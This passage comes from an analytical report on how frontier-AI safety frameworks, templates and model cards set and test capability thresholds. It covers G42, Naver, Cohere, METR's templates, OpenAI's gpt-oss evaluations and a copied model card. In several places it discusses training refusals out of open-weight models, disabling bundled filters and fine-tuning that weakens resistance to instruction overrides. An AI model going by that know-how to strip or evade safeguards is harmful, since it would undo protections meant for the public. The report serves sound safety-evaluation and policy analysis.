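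The costs also weaken the usual argument for leaving small developers alone, that they cannot afford to build anything dangerous. Magic is still behind the leaders, but a great many companies can afford $4 million.

### G42: numbered levels

G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, wrote the framework that most resembles Anthropic's. G42 says it had help from METR and from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The framework sets "Frontier Capability Thresholds" for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, with four Deployment Mitigation Levels against misuse and four Security Mitigation Levels against theft. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

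G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level the model needs, and it must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level.

In the passages that METR reproduces, G42's security levels 3 and 4 are nearly identical. Both should resist concerted attempts, with support from state programmes, to steal the weights. Level 3 also covers algorithmic secrets, which if anything makes it stricter. G42's summary page labels level 4 "Maximum Fortress" and lists no controls under it beyond "maximum security measures". RAND doubts that such security is possible yet, so a company that promises to withstand state-backed theft ought to explain how it would do so.

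G42 reduces the expert testing it has to do by first running public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model that is definitively below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below the threshold too. For example, another lab might have shown that its model is clearly not dangerous in biology, and that model might score 60% on a public biology benchmark. A G42 model that scores 55% would then need no expert testing.

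This method lets a small developer borrow evidence as well as terms. But it works only while someone else can clear models, which Anthropic was struggling to do by early 2026. The cleared models are getting old, and once G42's models outperform them, G42 will have to run the expensive tests itself. A model with specialised training could also be more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest. G42 recognises part of this problem and writes that biological design tools need their own measures.

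G42 usefully added that it may test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, where refusals could be weaker than in English. Its elicitation methods include better prompts, further training and access to tools, so some detail supports its "yes" in the bottom row of METR's table.

G42 promised an annual external review of its framework, annual transparency reports, and a rollout in three phases, the last of which would begin after a year. Its framework page has the framework available for download, but no review or transparency report. This is only weak evidence that G42 did not produce them, since they may exist elsewhere. The external review would cover only whether the framework is adequate. A board of four G42 officials is responsible for checking whether the company's models comply with it.

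### Naver: from "do not deploy" to an impact assessment

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and trains the HyperCLOVA X models. It dates the Korean text of its first framework (Naver, 2024) to 17 June 2024, less than a month after the summit. The English version divides the danger into loss of control, which it defines as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the main example.

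For loss of control, Naver set a goal of testing frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Anthropic's first policy uses the same two numbers, and Naver may have taken them from there. Naver did not explain what the tests would measure or which results would be cause for alarm.

The quarterly schedule may not have applied to Naver's own models. Naver reserved it for systems with the highest capabilities now available or expected soon, and set no evaluation cycle for the class below. In December 2025 one of Naver's reasoning models scored 44 on an index of general ability on which the leading models from Google and OpenAI scored 73, according to Finejin's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark*. That model was fairly small, and Naver may have had stronger ones. But a company with no frontier systems can keep a promise to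 test them every quarter without running any tests. Naver does not appear to have published any quarterly results.

For misuse, it classified systems on a grid by whether their purpose was general or special and by how much they needed guardrails. It allowed the release of general-purpose systems with little need for guardrails, provided they were monitored, and ruled out releasing special-purpose systems with a great need for them.

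On 7 July 2026 Naver replaced its 2024 document with a new version. *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) is about services such as Naver's shopping agent, and it calls the 2024 document a "Beta", a word the earlier text does not contain.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly its own models | Services, which may combine several companies' models |
| Severe harms it names | Loss of human control, biochemical weapons | None specifically; protecting life and physical safety is a general aim |
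| Timing of tests | Every three months, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Highest-risk case | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Final decision | Board | Board |

Naver's reasons make some sense. It now builds services from large and small models, both its own and other companies', and the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant but risky in a medical one. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company applied its new review process from design to launch for AI Tab, a product it unveiled in June. Naver also set up a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026. The new arrangements may well be better for ordinary users, who are more likely to encounter a bad answer about medicine than a bioweapon.

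The 2026 text is a weaker response to the Seoul pledge than the earlier version, though. It drops loss of control, the frontier class, the quarterly schedule and the one case in which Naver promised not to deploy. The strictest category now covers high-impact uses of AI as defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, so Naver in effect now takes its terms from national regulation instead of from the labs.

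Naver promised to share its work through publications such as an "AI Safety Progress Report", but no such report seems to be public yet. This counts against the hope that early promises become firmer with time, although the framework was only five months old by early December, so the report may not be due yet.

### Cohere: an argument against the thresholds

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, published its framework on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) linked the framework to its industry commitments. The title includes "Frontier Model Framework", but in the document Cohere argues against building such a framework around catastrophic thresholds.

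Cohere (2025) objects that research on catastrophic abilities often lacks clear threat models and developed methods. It says that studies of biological risk, for example, look at access to information but leave out the other steps from an idea to a weapon, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

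Cohere's main examples are a model whose CV summaries lead to discrimination in hiring, and one that writes insecure code. It rates the first high in both likelihood and severity. It considers malware and child sexual abuse material more severe but unlikely among its customers, because businesses control how employees use their systems. It concedes that the same models in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

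Cohere has a point about the evidence, which left even Anthropic unsure about its own models. Faced with similar uncertainty, Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, while Cohere set the danger aside because nobody had measured it well. Which response is right depends on how bad the harm would be and how much warning there would be. Waiting for observable evidence is a good rule for biased CV summaries, because a company can find and correct the fault, but a bad one for a weapon that could kill thousands the first time it works.

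Cohere has its own threshold, which it calls a "bright line": a model is acceptable for launch when tests show no significant regressions from previously launched versions. The rule can be tested with little effort, and it stops a company from sacrificing safety for speed between releases. However, it does almost nothing to guard against growing capabilities. If an old model answers 5% of dangerous biology questions, always uselessly, and a new one answers the same 5% correctly, the new model is more dangerous but has not regressed under this rule. A biology benchmark would even count the change as an improvement.

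Cohere rejects the labs' approach, but it does better on outside checks than that might suggest. Independent security firms try to break into its significant model releases before deployment, and it names the US standards agency NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence as possible participants in its red-teaming. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute commented on its framework. Cohere also promised to publish evaluation results, such as those from a test of bias in generated text.

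No later version of the framework seems to exist, but Cohere and a reseller have used it in sales. In June 2025, Cohere cited it when announcing a partnership to supply AI to defence and intelligence customers (Cohere, 2025). The reseller, Carahsoft, offers it to American government agencies as a whitepaper. The framework describes security controls that such buyers care about. Buyers might also assume from the words "frontier model framework" that Cohere has tested its models for weapons risks, but Cohere explains plainly on page 15 that it has not done so.

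### Where the six parts run out

| Part | Magic | G42 | Naver (2026) | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Four, including cyberattacks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Only in broad terms | Mostly everyday business harms |
| Testable level | A coding score, then illustrative levels | Partly, by comparison with other labs' models | None | No significant regression |
| Reported test | None for dangerous capabilities | None on its framework page | Apparently none | Bias tests; weapons out of scope |
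| Safeguard | Examples, with details to follow | Four levels each for misuse and theft | Chosen service by service | Filters and access controls in use |
| Consequence | Halt development | Restrict deployment or pause development | No stated condition for stopping | Fix regressions before launch |
| Outside check | Advice on the policy | Help with the policy, annual review promised | Advice from unnamed experts | Security tests of major releases |

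Magic and G42 borrowed the most from the frontier labs, and they mostly describe what they plan to do. They are specific about harms and consequences, but they promise the tests and many of the safeguards only for when a model needs them. Cohere borrowed the least and writes mostly about what it already does. It would rank last of the four by its use of the labs' terms, but might well rank first by current practice, though for a narrower set of dangers.

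The future tense is defensible for a company that really is far behind, because an expert biology trial would waste money on a model that struggles with school chemistry. Such a company can still fairly be expected to publish a cheap measurement of how far behind it is. Magic chose one but has not reported the score, and G42 has a comparison that it could publish in a single table. Omitting these results is harder to excuse than omitting a full weapons evaluation, because they would cost very little.

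### The signatories without a framework

When METR compiled its list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published substitutes. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, which METR does not accept as a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

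Larger signatories were more likely to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA all did, but of the other twelve signatories, only Magic, G42, Naver and Cohere did. This fits the prediction that companies are more precise when more people are watching, although the larger companies also had more staff to write the documents and more powerful models to cover.

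Open weights may be another reason. All of the six silent companies except Inflection have released models for anyone to download. Filters and account bans stop working once a model is on somebody else's computer, so a company writing an honest framework would have to name the abilities at which it would no longer release its weights. That is awkward for a company whose business depends on releasing them. Open weights cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta also released them and still wrote that it would not release a model at its high-risk threshold.

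Some of the six may have published a framework during 2026. Among the four that already had one, Naver published a weaker text that year and Magic promised a new framework. A signatory that published nothing lost very little, because METR 
listed its name on a page that few of its customers will ever open.

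## A ready-made policy for developers behind the frontier

A small developer that wants a safety policy can start from a template. METR, which advised Magic and G42 on their policies, has published *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for companies whose models trail the leading labs'. On paper, it has all six parts of a working threshold, including a stricter outside check than Anthropic's. But METR left the benchmark limits blank, and almost everything else in the policy depends on them.

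### Three conditions

A developer that adopts the template treats its model as safe to build and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if three conditions hold.

1. The model scores below every limit in a table of general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, maths and programming. METR suggests setting these limits conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.
2. It also scores below every limit in a table of cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR calls these limits Pre-Hazard Thresholds.
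3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences.

The third condition covers models that the other two could miss. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen but do badly at maths and general knowledge. METR warns that such design tools may need measures that the template lacks.

While all three conditions hold, the developer only has to publish its benchmark scores with each release, estimate how much more computing power would take a model over a limit, and share both with an outside auditor every three to six months. The design resembles Magic's coding trigger but uses more tests. Few companies rely this heavily on numbers, and METR singles out Magic and xAI for their emphasis on quantitative benchmarks.

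### What one failure triggers

If a model reaches any limit in either table, the developer must tell its chief executive and the auditor, and much more demanding rules apply immediately.

The developer first has to find tasks that any dangerous model could do, and then show that its own model cannot do them. To show this, testers must try to elicit the model's abilities as seriously as a malicious person with the weights might. They might fine-tune the model to attempt harmful tasks, give it tools, or run several copies together. METR suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that stand in for weapons work, and comparing those who have the model's help with those who do not.

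The developer's own committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out. Before the developer trains its leading model further, an outside party must also approve its safety case, a written argument that the training will not take the model past a hazardous level for which the developer lacks protections. Development stops if the developer goes beyond what the approved safety case allows, or if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities. The developer repeats the process every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. An outside organisation audits its compliance every year.

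METR's policy has no tier between its light and heavy rules, so one extra point on a maths test can take a company from running a few public benchmarks to needing someone else's permission to train its next model. Anthropic has never given outsiders this much power over its decisions. METR nevertheless cautions that the heavier rules may be inadequate for frontier labs, since it put most of its effort into the lighter ones.

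### A 2026 model against 2024 limits

METR prints reference scores beside the blanks in its template, so a reader can try filling it in. Suppose a developer sets each limit one percentage point below the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, or of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet where METR lists no GPT-4o score. This is more lenient than METR recommends, which is to set hazard limits "significantly below" both human experts and the reference models.

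Sarvam 30B is a suitable model to test. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained it from scratch, released its weights and uses it for conversational agents. It activates only 2.4 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is cheap to run. The scores below come from the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*.

| Test | What it covers | Reference | Limit | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.1%, over |
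| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 39.0% | 38.0% | No score |
| MATH | Competition maths | 76.6% | 75.6% | 97.0%, over |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 91.0% | 90.0% | 92.1%, over |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 57.4% | 56.4% | No score |
| BioLP-Bench | Errors in laboratory protocols | 20% | 19% | No score |
| eyeballvul | Finding software flaws | 13.1% | 12.1% | No score |
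| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 48.8% | 47.8% | 70.0%, over |

The first four tests are general and the rest are hazard tests. Sarvam 30B exceeds all four limits for which it has a score. Two of the comparisons are inexact because its maths score is from a 500-problem subset of MATH and its LiveCodeBench score is from a later set of problems than the reference score. It exceeds both of those limits by more than 20 points, so the mismatches probably do not matter.

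The MMLU result depends on how the developer fills in the blanks. If the developer had set its limits half a point below the references instead of a full point, the MMLU limit would be 85.2% and Sarvam 30B would pass. METR lists a score of 91.8% for o1, a stronger OpenAI model from later in 2024. A developer that chose o1 as its reference could set the limit at 90% and still be more than a point below o1's score.

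Sarvam AI has not adopted the template. If it had, it would have needed to finish the full tests before releasing the weights. If those tests could not rule out that the model could help with weapons, Sarvam AI would have had to protect the weights from theft, which in practice would have meant not releasing them for anyone to download. Under the template, it would also need an approved safety case for the "significantly larger and more capable models" it says it is ready to train.

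Sarvam AI published scores for seven other small open-weight models, and all of them exceed at least one limit. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model exceeds only the HumanEval limit, and Google's Gemma 27B exceeds only the MATH limit. Skill at short programming exercises seems a poor reason to test Mistral's model for weapons-related capabilities. With these limits, the light rules would apply to hardly any current model that a company would want to sell.

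### Behind the leaders, but how far from danger?

The word "pre-frontier" suggests a comparison with whichever models lead at the time, but the limits in the template are fixed. As models improve, a developer can exceed those limits while remaining behind the frontier. Suppose the leading models reach a dangerous level of capability in 2025 and a small developer stays two years behind. Its models reach that level in 2027, and it can truthfully describe itself as behind the frontier the whole time.

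The leading models have already passed some of the old markers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the best models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests, has also found that frontier models surpass its human-expert baselines. Being well behind these models is therefore much less reassuring than being well behind GPT-4o was.

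Developers of open-weight models still often judge a model's risk relative to what is already available. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model poses no risk of material uplift beyond "what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the same standard for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Unlike Sarvam AI, Meta includes scores on biology and cyberattack tests in its report.

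| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 25.0% | 38.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

The expert score for BioLP-Bench comes from METR's template, and the other figures come from Meta. CWM scores below gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, in every row. It would also fall just under the 19% limit for BioLP-Bench in the example above, though the limit is within Meta's 2.7-point margin of error. On the last three tests, however, CWM does about as well as the human experts. These comparisons are all accurate, but a company that wants to reassure people will naturally leave out the one with human experts.

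The relative standard also loosens over time. Suppose the industry accepts that a new open model adds no material risk if it scores at most three points above the best one available. After ten releases, the accepted score could be 30 points higher without any company breaking the rule. A fixed limit prevents this, but only if the developer doesn't change it. METR's template lets a developer change its limits with its own committee's approval, as long as it publishes the change.

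Fixed limits can also give false alarms. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 3 billion parameters that scores 80.2% on LiveCodeBench, far above the limit in the worked example and above Magic's 50% trigger. The same model lags larger ones on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about problems with checkable answers can fit into a small model, while broad knowledge needs many more parameters. If they are right, maths and coding scores will become even worse guides to whether a small model could help with a biological weapon, and developers will have to rely mainly on hazard tests.

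### The case for cheap tests

The argument for light policies starts from the observation that very low scores on capability tests are more informative than high ones. A high score on a biology quiz does not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, because the work involves much more than answering questions. But a model that cannot find an obvious mistake in a routine laboratory protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult one. Developers can therefore use simple tests to show that a weak model is unlikely to provide such help.

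Developers can also compare a new model with one that has already had fuller testing, as G42's framework allows. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such relative assessments as a common method. In its guide to safety policies, the UK government made the broader political argument that these policies should be proportionate and based on capabilities to avoid stifling innovation.

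Suppose 10 of 1,000 small models are dangerous. A screening test that takes little effort flags 9 of them, along with 200 of the 990 harmless models. The industry then runs 209 full evaluations instead of 1,000, but misses one dangerous model. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, especially if small developers would otherwise test nothing.

The value of this policy depends on both error rates. If the test catches only 5 of the 10 dangerous models because of poor elicitation, the other 5 go on sale with a clean result. If ordinary progress takes 900 of the harmless models over the limits, the industry has to run more than 900 full evaluations, and the test saves almost nothing. The scores in Sarvam AI's comparison suggest that the general limits already have this second problem.

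### The case against

The most obvious problem with the benchmarks is their age. Sarvam 30B's scores show that MATH and HumanEval no longer distinguish a modest model from a strong one. The biology tests have also changed. ProtocolQA belongs to the LAB-Bench suite, and *K-Bench* (2026) describes a revised suite with free-response tasks in more realistic settings. METR's template allows replacements, but a developer has to find or produce a new reference score for each one.

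Developers can also confuse different versions of a test. METR's reference values for ProtocolQA are for the multiple-choice version, on which human experts score 79%. OpenAI uses an open-ended version, on which an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If a developer took its limit of 56.4% from the multiple-choice version but ran the open-ended one, its model could match a strong expert and still stay under the limit.

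Small tests are also noisy. If a model gets 52% right on Meta's 82-question version of ProtocolQA, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 82), or about 5.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 63%. Such a result cannot show whether the model is above or below a 56.4% limit. Following METR's advice to set hazard limits far below the references would help, because then only clearly weak models would pass.

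Elicitation is a more serious weakness, since a developer can lower its model's score without cheating. GPT-4o's 57.4% on ProtocolQA came from taking the most common of 32 answers to each question. METR's template says only that a developer's tests "may use" such methods, so a developer can ask each question once and compare the result with GPT-4o's more strongly elicited score. The light rules require a real effort at elicitation only if the developer includes tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in steps, so a company can avoid that work by choosing question-and-answer tests.

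Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. On one biology test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, human experts scored about 20%, while OpenAI's released open-weight models scored about 0% because they always refused to answer. That score reflects the models' behavior as released, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Meta did not try this on CWM, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in language model development, though it intends to explore such training in future evaluations. The assumption is doubtful for open weights, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the modified model with others.

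The blanks where companies fill in their own limits may be the hardest problem to fix. A company can write 95% beside every test and publish a policy that looks rigorous but never applies. The outside auditor would see the scores, but under the light rules the auditor has no power to reject the limits. Readers can at least compare the limits with METR's references, while most vendors' claims don't allow even that check.

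A small developer using the template in 2026 would probably do best to drop the general benchmarks and set low limits on newer hazard tests, run on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. This would cost more than downloading MMLU, but it would measure hazardous capabilities, and a company would not need outside permission merely because its chatbot had general skills such as algebra.

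### A second template, for the Code of Practice

METR's other template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is for developers nearer the frontier. It follows the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which model providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR based the first version on the third draft of the Code and offered it in English, French and Simplified Chinese. An August 2025 version followed the final Code, and the November version added California's SB 53, with a key showing which passages come from which rules. METR released the template into the public domain, so anyone can copy it without permission or credit.

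The second template has fewer blanks. In the August version, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, METR refers to three models whose developers added safeguards as a precaution: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A new model that does about as well as these on the relevant benchmarks presumably belongs in the same tier, and its developer would not release the weights.

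This is a better reference point than GPT-4o or today's leading models. It stays fixed as the frontier moves, and it marks the level of capability at which three companies could no longer rule out serious danger. A small developer could use it for the first template with little effort. However, it relies on those companies' judgement, and none of them had established that its model was dangerous.

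The second template still contains some relative rules. Under one, developers do not have to apply the full security measures to a model that is inferior to one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This is reasonable for any single model, but each release of a better open model extends the exemption to more capable models.

METR warns that the example safeguards may be insufficient for their tiers. In the November version, it writes that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. On its index of company policies, METR describes both templates as "illustrative only" and not as recommendations.

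No company appears to have said publicly that it used either template. Some may have copied passages without credit, which would be hard to detect without comparing policies line by line, and others may never have heard of the templates. A free, editable policy should be easy to copy, but the worked example suggests why a small developer might not want to. If the developer filled in the blanks honestly, its current model would probably fail on the first day, and it would then have to pay for full tests and get an outsider's approval before training the next one.

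## Model cards from fine-tuners and open-weight developers

Most people who release a model publish no safety policy, so threshold language can reach their users only through the model card. The largest collection of cards is on Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.9 million public models by mid-2026. The models range from student homework to companies' main products, and individuals posted most of them.

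### How many cards discuss risk at all

The first large count, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), covered 32,000 cards. Only 17% had a section on risks and limitations, compared with 39% for the 100 most downloaded models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covered 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found risk text in 14%. Of those, 96% had text identical to that of an original set of 2,672 cards, so only about 0.6% of all cards had risk text of their own.

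A compressed copy of a model has much the same risks as the original, so its card should probably repeat the original card's description of them. Copying that description is less safe for a fine-tuned model, which may behave differently.

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024. Some training software automatically creates a card with "More information needed" under a heading for risks. When the researchers excluded these placeholders, the share of models with any risk documentation fell to 2.2%, well below earlier estimates. About 15.9% had an evaluation of any kind.

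In the newest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) kept only models with more than 100 downloads and used an automated tool to sort each model's documentation into standard fields.

| Study | Sample | Share with risk text |
|---|---|---|
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,000 cards | 17% |
| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 cards | 14%, mostly copied |
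| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models | 2.2%, without placeholders |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | 9.8% for safety risks, 16.7% for technical limitations |

The last row is the least certain. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of 100 Hugging Face cards, found that roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. The tool probably misses many statements written in ordinary prose.

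All these figures overstate how often model cards use threshold language, because "risk" here includes biased outputs, wrong answers and general disclaimers. Cards in the smaller study often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. However, counting every model equally makes documentation look worse than what a typical user sees. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a comparison in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded.

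Chakraborti and colleagues also examined which developers write about risk. In a group of 7,092 models with enough public information, those with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having risk documentation, after adjusting for size, popularity and other factors. But among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's leaderboard for language models, a rise of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with roughly half the odds of having risk documentation. Companies were no more likely than other developers to document risk in the larger group, and were less likely to do so among the leaderboard models. Only about 69 of the leaderboard models had any risk text, so the exact numbers for that group are uncertain, but the incentive is easy to understand, because the leaderboard ranks models on accuracy and gives no credit for describing risks.

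### Few signs of self-assigned levels

Two web searches, one for model cards mentioning ASL-2 and one for cards mentioning CBRN or capability thresholds, returned 40 results. No card in those results assigned its own model an ASL. This evidence is thin because search results show only extracts, which could omit a label deep inside a long card, and neither search used the phrase "Preparedness Framework". Still, if such labels were common, a search aimed at them should have found at least one.

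This counts somewhat against the prediction that tier names would spread furthest because they take no effort to adopt. Developers still have little reason to use a label unless it impresses somebody. People who download a small model mostly want to know its licence, its size and how well it does their task, and a safety level helps with none of these.

A more typical card in the results was kitsunea's *modelSmolLM2-assignment2*, for a fine-tuned version of a model with 135 million parameters. The card lists a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.2075, the training data as "an unknown dataset", and the model description as "More information needed". The card has none of the six parts of a working threshold, which hardly matters for a model this small, but the same template would be more worrying on a much larger one.

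### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The larger model fell short of High in all three of OpenAI's risk categories, but that result covered only the default version as released.

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI simulated an attacker by training private versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

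OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the results. In biology they were mixed:

- On questions about problems in virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, they all beat a strong PhD-level expert, who scored 63%.
- On finding errors in published laboratory protocols, they all fell short of the median expert's 42%.
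- On a new test built from unpublished protocols, they all fell short of a strong expert's 36.4%.

In cybersecurity, the specially trained version came within three percentage points of o3, an OpenAI model below High, on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks, even with hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the worst-case versions had not reached High in either field. The group based this judgement on mixed scores, since the models passed some of the expert marks and fell short of others.

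The outside review was better than most. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method using an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. SecureBio also ran its own tests.

OpenAI's second question was whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work, and OpenAI decided that with these available, gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. Because the standard was relative to other open models, the new releases made it easier to meet partway through the project. OpenAI also acknowledged that it was underestimating the rival models' capabilities because it had not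 given them the same worst-case training.

The work has two main limits. OpenAI did the worst-case training only on the larger model, and it could use only the methods available in 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and an attacker in 2028 will be able to use better methods on the same weights.

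### The same results under another name

On 31 January 2026, a small developer called Metanthropic announced Arvi 20B, which it claims in *Arvi 20B* (2026) "rivals frontier models" in maths, coding and agentic work. The *Arvi-20b Model Card* uses a lot of threshold language. For example, it says that Metanthropic's Safety Advisory Group reviewed adversarially fine-tuned versions of the model and concluded that they did not reach High capability under "our Preparedness Framework".

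Almost all of this is OpenAI's text with the name changed. Like OpenAI's text, the card describes a review by METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang that produced 22 recommendations, 11 of which were acted on, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. It also refers to "Metanthropic o3" and "our first-party products like ChatGPT". The card is almost certainly describing the review of OpenAI's model, not a second review.

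All 57 scores for arvi-20b in the card's main results table are also identical to OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-20b. This suggests the table was copied, because even a fresh test of identical weights normally gives slightly different scores. If Arvi is gpt-oss-20b under a new name, which the licence would allow, its true abilities would still match those of gpt-oss-20b.

The comparison column is labelled gpt-oss-20b, but its scores are not the ones OpenAI published. Of the 57 scores, 56 equal the arvi-20b score multiplied by 1.028 and rounded, which strongly suggests that they were calculated rather than measured. The exception is a maths score, where arvi-20b's 98.7% would have become 101.5% and the column gives 99.8%.

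Even as a summary of OpenAI's evidence, the card would be wrong about which model was tested. OpenAI did its worst-case training on the 120-billion-parameter model, but Metanthropic attributes the result to a model with 21 billion parameters. The smaller model would probably be less dangerous, but no test in either card establishes that.

Very few people can have relied on any of this, since a copy of the model's Hugging Face page, *Arvi-20B* (2025), shows 21 downloads in a month. One obscure card can't show how common the practice is, but it does reveal a weakness in the argument, drawn from Spence, that a careless company would find a detailed test report hard to match. Such a company can copy somebody else's report, which takes almost as little effort as writing "ASL-3". The detail does make the copying easy to prove, though, once somebody compares the two documents.

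### Why a base model's result does not cover its fine-tunes

A test result covers one set of weights, tested with particular tools and a particular amount of effort. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss is below High doesn't establish that a model built on it is also below High, though an honest fine-tuner might still assume it does.

Fine-tuning can add abilities, and usually that is the purpose. *CyberSecQwen-4B* is a version of Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model, fine-tuned to classify software weaknesses and analyse threats. Its developer promotes it as better than a Cisco model twice its size and reports an average score of 66.6% over five runs on one public test of these tasks. The tasks are defensive, and the score does not indicate danger. But an earlier result for Qwen3-4B's cybersecurity skills would not describe this model, because the developer set out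 to change those skills.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when nobody intends it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training with small, seemingly harmless changes. Standard tests often missed the damage.

OpenAI measured something similar in its own models. In October 2025 it released fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that label content according to a written policy, as a moderator would. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the originals as ordinary chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. These are some of the scores for the smaller model, where higher is better:

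| Test | gpt-oss-20b | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, violent wrongdoing | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Safe answers, non-violent wrongdoing | 65.6% | 58.5% |
| Safe answers, suicidal or self-harm intent | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| Safe answers, sexual content involving minors | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Resisting attempts to override instructions | 63.9% | 51.2% |

Most of these scores fell, but one rose by ten points, and on an easier set of tests most changes were small. OpenAI could not fully explain why scores for following the right instructions dropped. A fine-tuner has to test a model to know whether it has improved or worsened.

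Protections outside the weights, such as a lab's filters, monitoring and account bans, do not come with a download. Casper and colleagues point out that even if the developer supplies a filter alongside the weights, a user can trivially disable it. Security for the weights also becomes irrelevant once they are public. If a product instead calls a lab's model over the internet, the lab can keep its filters in place.

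An ASL is therefore especially unsuitable for a fine-tuner to inherit, because it is a set of safeguards that Anthropic itself operates. A finding such as "below High" is about ability, so it can still apply, at least partly, to the fine-tuned model.

### When part of the result does carry over

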